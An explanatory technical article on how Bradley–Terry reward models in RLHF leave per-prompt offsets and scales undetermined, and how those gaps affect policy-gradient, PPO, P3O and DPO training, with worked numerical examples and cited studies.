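# Comparing Bradley–Terry rewards across prompts in reinforcement learning

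## What do comparisons leave undetermined in a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' answers. Usually, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate network learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Each choice concerns a single request, but the last step averages scores over many thousands of requests. This raises the questions of whether a score of 3 means the same on one request as on another, and how training is affected if it does not.

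Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of today's post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Developers also fine-tune models on example answers and use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF is used mostly for qualities a program cannot check, such as tone and helpfulness. The usual reason for working from comparisons, given by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, is that labelers often find it hard to score a single response.

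### The two stages of RLHF

A language model replies to a prompt, x, with a response, y. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response to each prompt. Before RLHF, developers fine-tune the model on example answers so that it responds to requests. This fine-tuned model is the reference policy, π_ref. RLHF starts from π_ref, and a penalty keeps the trained policy close to it.

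In the first stage, the reference policy generates responses to a set of prompts, and labelers mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Each label is a triple (x, y_w, y_l) of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Developers use these triples to train the reward model, a network r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, in which the reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with one added linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number.

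In the second stage, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Labelers take no part in this stage. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others copied, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

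To get from choices to scores, the first stage needs an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and its later formulation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Statisticians have long used it to rank sports players from the results of their matches. For responses it reads:

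P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, and dividing the numerator and denominator of the first form by exp r(x, y₁) gives the second. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 higher than the other wins with probability 0.73, and one that scores 2 higher wins with probability 0.88.

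*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators that is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. Every response has a fixed utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. The score is then measured in units of annotator disagreement, so the size of score differences can vary between prompts if the amount of disagreement does.

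Training picks the reward model that makes the observed labels most probable. The log-likelihood of a dataset is

L(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with one term for each labeled comparison. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives from it the loss that developers minimize in practice, which is the same quantity with its sign reversed and averaged over the dataset. The procedure amounts to logistic regression on differences between scores.

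The second stage then maximizes

J(π) = E_x { E_y [r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) },

where x comes from the training prompts and y from the policy's own responses to x. The KL divergence is the average, over those responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies agree on a prompt and grows as they part. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it has seen, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

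The outer average E_x combines scores from different prompts, counting one unit of score on a request for a poem the same as one unit on a request for medical advice. Nothing in the first stage compared those two units or their zero points.

### Adding a constant to one prompt

Let δ be any function of the prompt alone, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + δ(x). For every labeled comparison,

r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l) = [r(x, y_w) + δ(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + δ(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l),

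so every term of L, and therefore L itself, is the same for r′ as for r.

The constant δ(x) is the prompt offset. More labels or more careful labelers do not help to find it, because it cancels from each comparison. Having people rank several responses to a prompt at once does not help either. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, multiplies ratios of the same exponentials, and the factor exp δ(x) cancels from each ratio.

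Suppose a reward model gives the two responses to prompt A scores of 2 and 1, and the two responses to prompt B scores of 7 and 5. The predicted probability that the better response wins is σ(1) = 0.73 on A and σ(2) = 0.88 on B. Subtracting 10 from both scores on B gives −3 and −5 but leaves the gap between them, and therefore the predicted probability, unchanged. The labels therefore support both sets of scores equally well. However, both responses to B outscore both responses to A before the subtraction, and both score lower afterwards. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the top score from each prompt would give B's response a 0.993 probability of beating A's under the first set of scores and 0.007 under the second.

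Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions r and r′ as equivalent if and only if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f. This relation sorts all reward functions into classes. Every member of a class implies the same preference probabilities, so comparisons can at best identify the class. Wu and colleagues define the same relation with δ(x) in place of f(x) and write [r] for the class that contains r. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all members of a class share one optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective, but Wu and colleagues show that a common training algorithm can make different updates for two members of the same class.

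Each class contains one mathematically convenient member. Rafailov and colleagues obtain it from any r in the class by subtracting β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the reference policy's average of exp(r(x, y)/β) on prompt x. The result equals β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where π is the optimal policy for r. This fixes the offset for every prompt by convention, so it adds no information about whether the responses to A are better than the responses to B.

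The usual test of a reward model cannot reveal a wrong offset either. Developers hold back some labeled pairs and count how often the model scores the preferred response higher, but both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the offset shifts their scores equally. A proof in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) relies on the fact that a family of reward functions can reproduce people's true preference probabilities exactly without containing the true reward, as long as it contains the true reward plus some shift for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly warns against interpreting a raw score as an absolute utility.

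### The comparison graph

Statisticians reach the same result by drawing the data as a graph. Each point is an object being compared, such as a player in sports or a prompt–response pair in a preference dataset, and a line joins two points if somebody has compared them.

The likelihood depends only on the score differences between points joined by a line in the comparison graph. If we add an amount zᵢ to each point's score, those differences stay the same only if zᵢ = zⱼ wherever a line joins i and j. So z must take a single value throughout each connected piece of the graph, though it may differ freely between pieces. In matrix terms, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) state in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that the Laplacian of a connected graph, a matrix that records which points have been compared, sends to zero only vectors whose entries are all equal. A connected graph thus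 leaves one constant free, and the usual remedy is to require that all scores sum to zero.

That remedy is enough only if comparisons link all the responses, directly or through other responses. When labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, nothing links different prompts, so each prompt is a separate component with its own free constant. Similarly, if players in two chess leagues never play each other, the results rank the players within each league but don't show which league is stronger. A dataset of 33,000 prompts, the size of InstructGPT's, leaves at least 33,000 constants free, and requiring all scores to sum to zero removes only one of them. With two responses per prompt, the comparisons can determine at most 33,000 score differences, half the 66,000 numbers needed to specify every score.

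A single prompt can have more than one free constant, because its comparisons may not connect all of its responses. Sun and colleagues point out that in typical datasets each response takes part in only one comparison. If a prompt has four responses and labelers compare the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the data do not connect the two pairs, so the prompt has two free constants, one for each pair. A reward model's ranking of the first response against the third then depends on what the network has generalized from other data.

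### Why a trained network has definite offsets anyway

A reward model outputs a specific number, such as 7, even though the preference labels determine rewards only up to an additive constant. Something else in training must therefore set that constant, and three things can: weight sharing among prompts, the network's initial state, and regularization.

A reward model has no separate parameter for each prompt's offset. It scores everything with one set of weights, so what it learns about differences within prompts also affects the level of its scores on each prompt. Suppose a toy reward model uses only length and has learned from the labels that people prefer longer answers, at a rate of 0.01 per word. On prompt A, responses of 200 and 100 words score 2 and 1. On prompt B, responses of 700 and 500 words score 7 and 5. No labeler judged an answer to B to be worth more than an answer to A;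 B's scores are higher because the model applies the same rate to longer responses. A second toy model might apply that rate to the number of words above or below the length the prompt specifies. If B specifies 1,000 words and A specifies no length, this model gives −3 and −5 on B and leaves A's scores unchanged. These are the two sets of scores from the example above, and which set the network produces depends entirely on which feature it uses.

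A learned reward also depends on its initial values. For a given comparison, the gradient of the loss pushes the preferred response's score up by 1 − σ(gap) and the rejected response's score down by the same amount. If every response had its own freely adjustable score, the average of each pair would therefore never change. In a real network the averages do drift, because an update for one pair changes the weights that score all the others. But if the final linear layer includes a constant term, that term cancels from every difference, so it receives no gradient from the labels and keeps its initial value unless some other part of the training changes it.

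Regularization, which adds a penalty for large scores or large weights, can fully determine the offsets. Classical Bradley–Terry fitting needs something similar for another reason. Fang and colleagues note that an object that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite estimated score, and with one comparison per pair, every preferred response is such an object. A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared scores, makes the solution finite and unique. It also centers each isolated pair on zero, because that gives the smallest sum of squares for a given gap.

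*Helping or Herding?* (2023) constrains only the offset, by adding a penalty of [r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l)]², the squared sum of the two scores in a pair, to the training objective. If the gap stays at 1 on prompt A and 2 on prompt B, the penalty is smallest when the scores are 0.5 and −0.5 on A and 1 and −1 on B. This produces a third ordering between the prompts, in which B has both the best response and the worst. The penalty was meant for combining several reward models, which may have different offsets for the same prompt even when they agree on every preference. It makes their scores easier to combine, but it does so by assuming, without any judgment from labelers, that the average pair is equally good on every prompt.

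The algebra does not determine how much each of these influences contributes to a real network's offsets, nor does it imply that the offsets are noise. A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a good deal about text, and some of what it learned may affect the offsets through the shared weights. In *Poolwise* (2026), removing an estimate of each prompt's typical score lowered the quality of the responses that six reward models selected from a pool spanning many prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude from the equivalence of rewards that one should avoid directly comparing responses to different prompts, which is sound advice if the labels are the only source of information.

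## Why does reward scale differ from prompt to prompt?

A prompt offset moves all the scores on a prompt up or down together, but prompts can also differ in how far apart their scores are. Labels provide more information about these gaps than about offsets, because doubling every gap on a prompt changes the predicted win probabilities, while adding a constant to every score does not. Enough labels therefore determine the size of a fitted gap, but that size combines how much better one response is with how consistently people notice the difference.

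### Utility divided by noise

Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a utility u(x, y), which measures how good it is in a unit that stays the same across prompts. Annotators perceive this utility as u(x, y) + s(x)ε, where ε is random noise and s(x) sets the size of the noise on prompt x, and they pick the response with the higher perceived utility. Let the noise be independent for each response and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε < t) = exp(−e^(−t)).

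Write d for the utility gap divided by the noise size, [u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)] / s(x). Response y₁ wins if ε₂ < ε₁ + d. If ε₁ takes the value t, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Averaging over t, which has density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)), and substituting w = e^(−t) gives

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−w(1 + e^(−d))) dw = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of d. Sun and colleagues give the same formula for players whose performance varies from game to game, and remark that one can absorb the noise size into the utilities. That is harmless when the noise has one size throughout. If it differs by prompt, each prompt's scores absorb a different number:

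r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = a(x) · [u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)], with a(x) = 1/s(x).

The factor a(x) is the prompt scale. Labels determine the product of a(x) and the utility gap, but not the two factors separately. For example, a utility gap of 2 with noise of size 1 and a utility gap of 10 with noise of size 5 both give a win probability of 0.88. Labeling more responses to the same prompt determines the ratios between its utility gaps, such as whether the first response beats the second by twice as much as the second beats the third. But a(x) multiplies all of those gaps, so it cancels from the ratios and remains undetermined.

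The same problem arises in discrete-choice models, which economists use to infer what people value from decisions such as whether to drive or take the bus to work. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that the data identify only the products of the scale parameter and the coefficients, so researchers usually set the scale to 1. The parameter still exists, however, and matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. As the scale approaches zero, all options become equally likely, and as it grows without limit, the best option is always chosen. The SAS manual *The BCHOICE Procedure*, drawing on Train's 2009 textbook, describes the coefficients as effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors.

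Some researchers have tried to estimate the noise separately from tastes. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows some consumers to choose more randomly than others and tests the idea on 10 data sets. Hess and Rose answer in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the attempt is misguided. They think these models fit better because they allow more flexible distributions of tastes, and that scale remains confounded with tastes. They distinguish these models from ones that tie scale to measured characteristics of the person or the choice, such as Swait and Louviere's 1993 model, but warn that differences in taste can still appear as differences in scale there.

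The equivalent for a reward model would be to assume that some defect, such as a factual error, lowers utility by the same amount on every prompt. We could then infer the noise on each prompt from how reliably annotators reject responses with that defect. But an error in a trivia answer probably lowers utility less than an error in a drug dose, and we wanted to learn the size of that difference.

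### From agreement to score gaps

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of annotators who choose the better response.

| Share choosing the better response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |

The reward gap grows faster as agreement nears 100%. Moving from 95% to 99% agreement adds 1.65 to the gap, about four times as much as moving from 50% to 60%. The figures also depend on the assumed noise distribution. Sun and colleagues describe the Thurstonian model, which uses Gaussian noise. Under it, the gap at 99% agreement is about 9 times the gap at 60%, compared with about 11 times under Bradley–Terry.

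The gap between two answers' rewards therefore measures how reliably people agree on which is better. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Kentucky, and both answers are correct but one misspells a word. If 99% of annotators choose the clean answer, the gap is 4.60. A second prompt asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and one answer overlooks a dangerous interaction that most annotators don't know about. If 60% choose the safe answer, the gap is 0.41. In reinforcement learning, fixing the typo would then raise the reward about eleven times as much as avoiding the interaction. The size of the gap also affects how far training moves the policy on each prompt.

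Agreement carries some information about importance, since large differences in quality are usually easier to see than small ones. The noise may be roughly constant among responses to a single prompt, so a larger reward gap between them can reasonably be read as a larger difference in quality. Between prompts, a larger gap can equally come from a question that is easier to judge.

### Labels that all agree

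When all the labels on a pair of responses agree, including when there is only one label, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is finite only if training penalizes large scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores.

The size of the gap then depends on the penalty. For a single pair with scores g/2 and −g/2, whose label always favors the same response, setting the derivative of the penalized loss to zero gives σ(−g) = λg/2. The same annotator behavior therefore produces a gap of about 2.1 for λ = 0.1, 3.9 for λ = 0.01 and 5.8 for λ = 0.001.

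Stopping training early has a similar effect. For each label, the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the reward gap shrinks from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.05 at 2.94 and 0.01 at 4.60. The gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly, so its final size depends on how long training runs.

Training on the Bradley–Terry loss widens score gaps more on some prompts than on others, because a reward model uses the same weights to score similar pairs. If labels on similar pairs conflict, their gradients cancel at a finite gap, at least until the network starts to memorize individual pairs. But training keeps widening the gap when the labels always follow an obvious feature, such as a correct answer to simple arithmetic. Longer training should therefore spread out the scores on clear-cut prompts relative to those on contested ones.

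### People who disagree

The noise discussed so far is random error around a utility that all annotators share, but annotators also differ in what they want. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of Bradley–Terry models for such populations. Each group has its own scores, and the overall win probability is the weighted average of the groups' win probabilities.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response y₁ and 40% prefer y₂, all of them strongly, with a reward gap of 4 in favor of their own choice. Each annotator picks their preferred response 98% of the time, but across the population y₁ wins only 59.6% of comparisons. A single reward model fits a gap of 0.39, almost the same as if every annotator slightly preferred y₁.

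Gaps shrink even when all annotators prefer the same response. If half the annotators have a gap of 6 and the other half a gap of 1, y₁ wins 86% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 1.85, less than the two groups' average of 3.5. The logistic function flattens as gaps grow, so strong preferences add little to the average win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The minority needs that information badly. If 80% of users vote against mentioning the grant and 20% vote for it, the fitted reward gap is 1.39 against mentioning it, whether the grant is worth ten dollars or ten thousand to those who qualify.

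### Which responses people compared

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, and their momentary errors. Hidden context can produce win probabilities that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. For example, three responses have three pairwise win probabilities, but a Bradley–Terry model has only two independent score gaps to match them.

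In that case the fitted scores depend on which responses people compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a response's average probability of beating the alternatives, which corresponds to a well-known voting rule. This happens because maximum likelihood makes each response's predicted average win rate against the pool match the observed average, even when it cannot match the individual win rates.

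When annotators' preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the reward gap between two responses can depend on which other responses are compared. Suppose 60% of annotators like a blunt answer best and the rest like it least, while nobody minds a bland answer. If annotators compare only these two, the blunt answer scores 0.41 higher. Suppose we then add a copy of the bland answer with an obvious mistake, which loses to the original 99% of the time and to the blunt answer 60% of the time. The bland answer now wins 69.5% of its comparisons on average and the blunt one 60%. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts the bland answer 0.29 ahead, although no annotator has changed their mind about either.

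How often this matters depends on how badly real labels violate the Bradley–Terry model. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suspects that they rarely satisfy its assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order still agrees with expected utility, the average utility over all hidden contexts, if the variation from hidden context has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses. They also prove that without such an assumption, no method can always recover this order from comparisons alone. The first result concerns only the order of the scores, so it doesn't put gaps on different prompts into a common unit.

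### Estimating a scale for each prompt or pair

Several methods drop the assumption of a single scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each response a mean score and a variance, which is high when hidden context matters for that response. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method thus detected the mixture of two objectives without information about which objective each label reflected.

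Modeling each response's reward with a mean and a variance can help show whether a small gap between two responses comes from indifference or from disagreement among annotators. But it does not recover the prompt's reward scale. The predicted win probability depends on the difference between the two means divided by the square root of the summed variances, and multiplying every mean and standard deviation on a prompt by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged.

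*MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates a scale for each prompt. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons, using β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the score. It starts from Mallows's 1957 model of rankings, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from a central ranking. A dispersion index φ(x) between 0 and 1 controls how fast the probability falls. When φ(x) is near 0, almost everyone gives the central ranking, as one would expect for "1 + 1 = ?". When φ(x) is 1, all rankings are equally likely, and a question about the best American city to live in is closer to this case.

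In one version of the method, the win probability is σ(−2 log φ(x) · gap), and setting −2 log φ(x) to 1 gives ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues estimate the index φ(x) from the entropy of the language model's output, a measure of how spread out its predictions are. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the calculation as a normalized entropy over the preferred and rejected responses. Adding the index to other preference-training methods raised Llama3-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate by nearly 2%. The estimate needs no extra labels, but it assumes that the model is uncertain where people disagree, and a model's output can have low entropy even on a question that divides its users.

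*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate scale τ for each pair during training. The loss is −τ log σ(gap/τ) + ρτ, where ρ is a constant and τ has a lower and an upper limit. If a share p of annotators prefers the better response, the best-fitting reward gap is τ log[p / (1 − p)]. In this version of the loss, τ goes to its upper limit when agreement is high and to its lower limit when agreement is close to 50%. With limits of 0.1 and 5 and a suitable ρ, 60% agreement gives a gap of 0.04 and 99% agreement gives a gap of 23. The second gap is more than 500 times the first, compared with 11 times if τ were the same for both pairs.

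MallowsPO does the reverse for a given rate of agreement. Its factor −2 log φ(x) is large on clear-cut prompts, so a smaller gap reproduces the same win probability. The factor also multiplies the gradient, so clear-cut prompts get more weight early in training and the resulting policy depends on when training stops. Hong and colleagues derive τ from the same labels as the gap, so their method amounts to a different rule for turning agreement into score gaps, one that treats clear preferences as strong ones.

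In their experiments on three simulated robot-control tasks, with labels generated from a known true reward, the rule raised the best policy's return from 2,724 to 2,875 on HalfCheetah, from 2,918 to 3,177 on Ant and from 1,325 to 1,692 on Hopper. The reward models' accuracy at predicting preferences changed by less than one percentage point. On Ant, the fitted τ rose steadily with the true difference in reward. But each task has a single true reward with a single unit, so the experiments show that τ can track the strength of preferences within a task but don't establish whether it does so between tasks.

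The language experiments covered many prompts. On a summarization dataset, τ was higher for pairs where annotators had recorded a stronger preference on a 1-to-4 scale. On single-turn dialogue, with Claude 2 as the judge, Llama-2 7B's win rate against its starting model was 53.4% with ordinary DPO and 56.0% with a variant of the method. The variant was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences (53.6% versus 54.4%), so better prediction of the labels does not explain the higher win rate. But a win rate counts every prompt equally and ignores the margin of each win, so it cannot test whether the new reward gaps reflect how much each prompt matters.

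## Does a prompt's offset change what reinforcement learning learns?

An offset adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the differences in reward between those responses. If prompts come from a fixed list and the policy answers each one once, offsets change neither the average update nor the best policy. They do change individual updates, because training estimates each update from a small number of sampled responses. They can also change the objective in longer conversations, where one answer influences what the user asks next.

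### The average update and the best policy

Policy gradient methods make a response more likely in proportion to its reward. For a prompt x, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's weights is

g(x) = E_y[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)],

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. Adding δ(x) to every reward adds this term to the gradient:

E_y[δ(x) ∇ log π(y | x)] = δ(x) Σ_y π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = δ(x) Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = δ(x) ∇1 = 0.

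The last step holds because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the weights are. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same argument to show that subtracting a baseline adds no bias, and an offset is a baseline with the opposite sign. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies the argument to training with a KL penalty, where the penalized reward is r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

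The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective on each prompt is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

An offset multiplies exp(r(x, y)/β) by exp(δ(x)/β) for every response. The normalizing constant Z(x) averages these exponentials, so it is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues rely on this property in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), where they train models on rankings of programs by the tests each one passes.

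A real network uses the same weights for all prompts and may be unable to reach this optimum on each one. Offsets still don't change how the objective ranks policies, because they add the same number, E_x[δ(x)], to J(π) for every policy.

### Individual updates

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0. The better response has probability σ(θ), where the logit θ is the only adjustable parameter. At θ = 0 both responses are equally likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. Training samples one response and multiplies its gradient by its reward.

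| Offset | Update if the better response comes up | Update if the worse response comes up | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

With an offset of 10, both rewards are large and positive, so training reinforces whichever response it samples. It reinforces the better response slightly more, and that small difference is the only learning signal. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by √n, so 441 samples at this offset give the same precision as one sample at an offset of zero.

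The noise can also change where training ends up. Suppose we add one sampled update to θ with a learning rate of 1. With no offset, the probability of the better response becomes 0.62 or 0.50, depending on which response is sampled, for an average of 0.56. With an offset of 10, it becomes 0.996 or 0.007, for an average of 0.50. When it falls to 0.007, the mean gradient also falls, from 0.25 to less than 0.007. The offset therefore doesn't change the expected gradient at a given policy, but it does change the policy that training reaches after a finite step. Smaller steps and larger batches reduce this effect.

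A baseline removes this noise if it moves with the offset. In the first row of the table, the offset of −0.5 has the same effect as subtracting the average reward, which is the ideal case. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that, for the average gradient to stay the same, the baseline must be independent of the response whose reward it adjusts, given the prompt. One popular choice is the leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. An offset changes the reward and this baseline by the same amount, so it cancels in every sample. Subtracting the mean of the whole group, including the response itself, breaks the independence condition but only multiplies the leave-one-out gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. With eight responses, every update shrinks by an eighth.

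*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) removed the baseline on standard reinforcement learning tasks such as simulated control. This substantially increased variance, especially on long continuous-control tasks. The tasks tested have no per-prompt offsets, but the average reward that the baseline would have subtracted affects the update in the same way an offset would.

### PPO and its critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Wu and colleagues describe as the default algorithm for RLHF, gets its baseline from a critic. The critic predicts the reward from the prompt and the part of the response written so far, and the policy update depends on how the outcome differs from that prediction. PPO also clips updates to limit how far one batch can change the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word).

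Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if, for a fixed set of prompts and response pairs, it makes identical updates to the policy under any two rewards that differ only by prompt offsets. This is stricter than requiring the average gradient to stay the same. They prove that PPO is not invariant when the critic starts from the same initial values under both rewards.

Their proof follows the offset through PPO's advantage estimates. The advantage of token t, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected, is

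A_t = Σ_k (γλ)^k [r_(t+k) + γV(s_(t+k+1)) − V(s_(t+k))].

V(s) is the critic's prediction after the text s, γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how much weight later prediction errors get. The reward model's score arrives at the last token, so if the critic stays the same, an offset δ(x) adds (γλ)^k δ(x) to the advantage of the token k places before the last. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an offset of 10 adds 10 to the last token's advantage and 3.6 to the advantage of the token 20 places earlier.

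When γλ is below 1, an offset that the critic has not learned can change even the average update. The amount it adds to a token's advantage depends on how soon the response ends, which depends partly on the tokens the policy chooses. With an offset of 10 and γλ = 0.95, a token that ends the response immediately gets the full 10, while one that postpones the end by 20 tokens gets 3.6. A positive offset therefore favors short responses, and a negative one favors long responses. When γλ = 1, every token gets the same addition, and the average effect is zero.

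The critic can learn the offset, because PPO trains it to predict the rewards that responses receive. Adding δ(x) to those rewards raises the best prediction by δ(x). If γ = 1, it does so at every token of the response, so once the critic has learned the offset, all the differences in the formula return to their old values. In fact, running PPO on r + δ with initial critic V gives the same updates as running it on r with initial critic V − δ. Similarly, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for agents that learn the value of each action, certain additions to the reward have the same effect throughout learning as a change in the initial values.

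Wu and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this reply because it assumes the same initial critic. It shows that an offset acts like an initial error in the critic, and the damage depends on how long that error lasts. Critics can take a while to become useful. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, a critic without prior training predicted worse than a constant at 30 of 58 logged steps.

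### An algorithm that uses only differences

Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, pairwise proximal policy optimization (P3O), does without a critic. They start from the policy gradient with the policy's expected reward as the baseline, and replace that expectation with the reward of a second sampled response. Averaging over both orders of the pair gives

g(x) = ½ E_(y₁,y₂)[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ∇ log(π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x))].

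The offset cancels within each pair before any averaging. In the example with two responses, the standard deviation of this estimate is 0.25 at every offset. P3O adds clipping, as PPO does, and remains invariant to the offset.

A prompt's offset doesn't affect DPO either. Wu and colleagues test an online version, in which the policy writes two new responses and the reward model labels the first as preferred with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The offset cancels in that difference, so it changes neither the probability nor the updates.

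The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts, with a 6-billion-parameter policy, and question answering on Anthropic's HH dataset, with policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for PPO and reused it for the other algorithms. They also doubled PPO's batch size so that each algorithm saw the same number of responses, although P3O and DPO then saw half as many prompts. The models they compared on question answering had these averages:

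| | Reward | KL divergence per response | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.83 | 80 |
| DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 89 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 109 |
| Starting model | −1.195 | 0 | 113 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, P3O won 57.0% of comparisons against PPO and 69.3% against the starting model, while DPO won 45.4% against P3O. On summarization, P3O and PPO reached almost the same highest reward, but P3O diverged less from the starting model to reach it. DPO diverged 25% more than P3O for the same reward.

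These results favor P3O as a whole but don't show how much of its advantage comes from ignoring offsets. P3O and PPO also differ in whether they use a critic, whether they assign credit to tokens or whole responses, and how many prompts they see. DPO is as invariant to offsets as P3O but performed worse, so invariance can't explain the gap between them. The additional experiments varied the KL coefficient and the clipping but not the offsets. A direct test would add a known random constant to each prompt's scores and train again. P3O's updates would stay the same by construction, and any systematic change in PPO's results would measure the harm from offsets.

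### When the policy influences the next prompt

The proofs above assume that the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives. In a conversation with several turns, the policy's first answer affects what the user writes next. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) models such conversations as a decision process whose state is the full history up to the current turn. A reward model that scores each reply treats that history as the prompt, so every history has its own offset.

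Take a conversation with two replies. Let x₁ be the opening prompt, y₁ the first answer, x₂ the history up to and including the user's next message, and y₂ the second answer. Training maximizes the expected value of r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂), less any KL penalty. Offsets add

E[δ(x₁)] + E[δ(x₂)]

to this objective. The first term is the same for every policy. The second depends on the policy, because the first answer helps determine x₂. If D(x₁, y₁) is the average of δ(x₂) over the user's possible replies to y₁, the gradient gains the term

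E[D(x₁, y₁) ∇ log π(y₁ | x₁)].

This is zero if D is the same for every first answer, since D is then another offset on x₁. If D varies, training favors first answers that lead to histories with high offsets.

Suppose a user mentions chest pain. One answer asks about the symptoms, and another changes the subject to healthy recipes. Asking about the symptoms scores 1 higher, and the assistant's second reply would be equally good in either conversation. But the reward model's offset happens to be 3 higher for conversations about recipes. No labeler compared a second reply about symptoms with one about recipes. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the optimal policy asks about the symptoms 73% of the time without the offset and 12% of the time with it.

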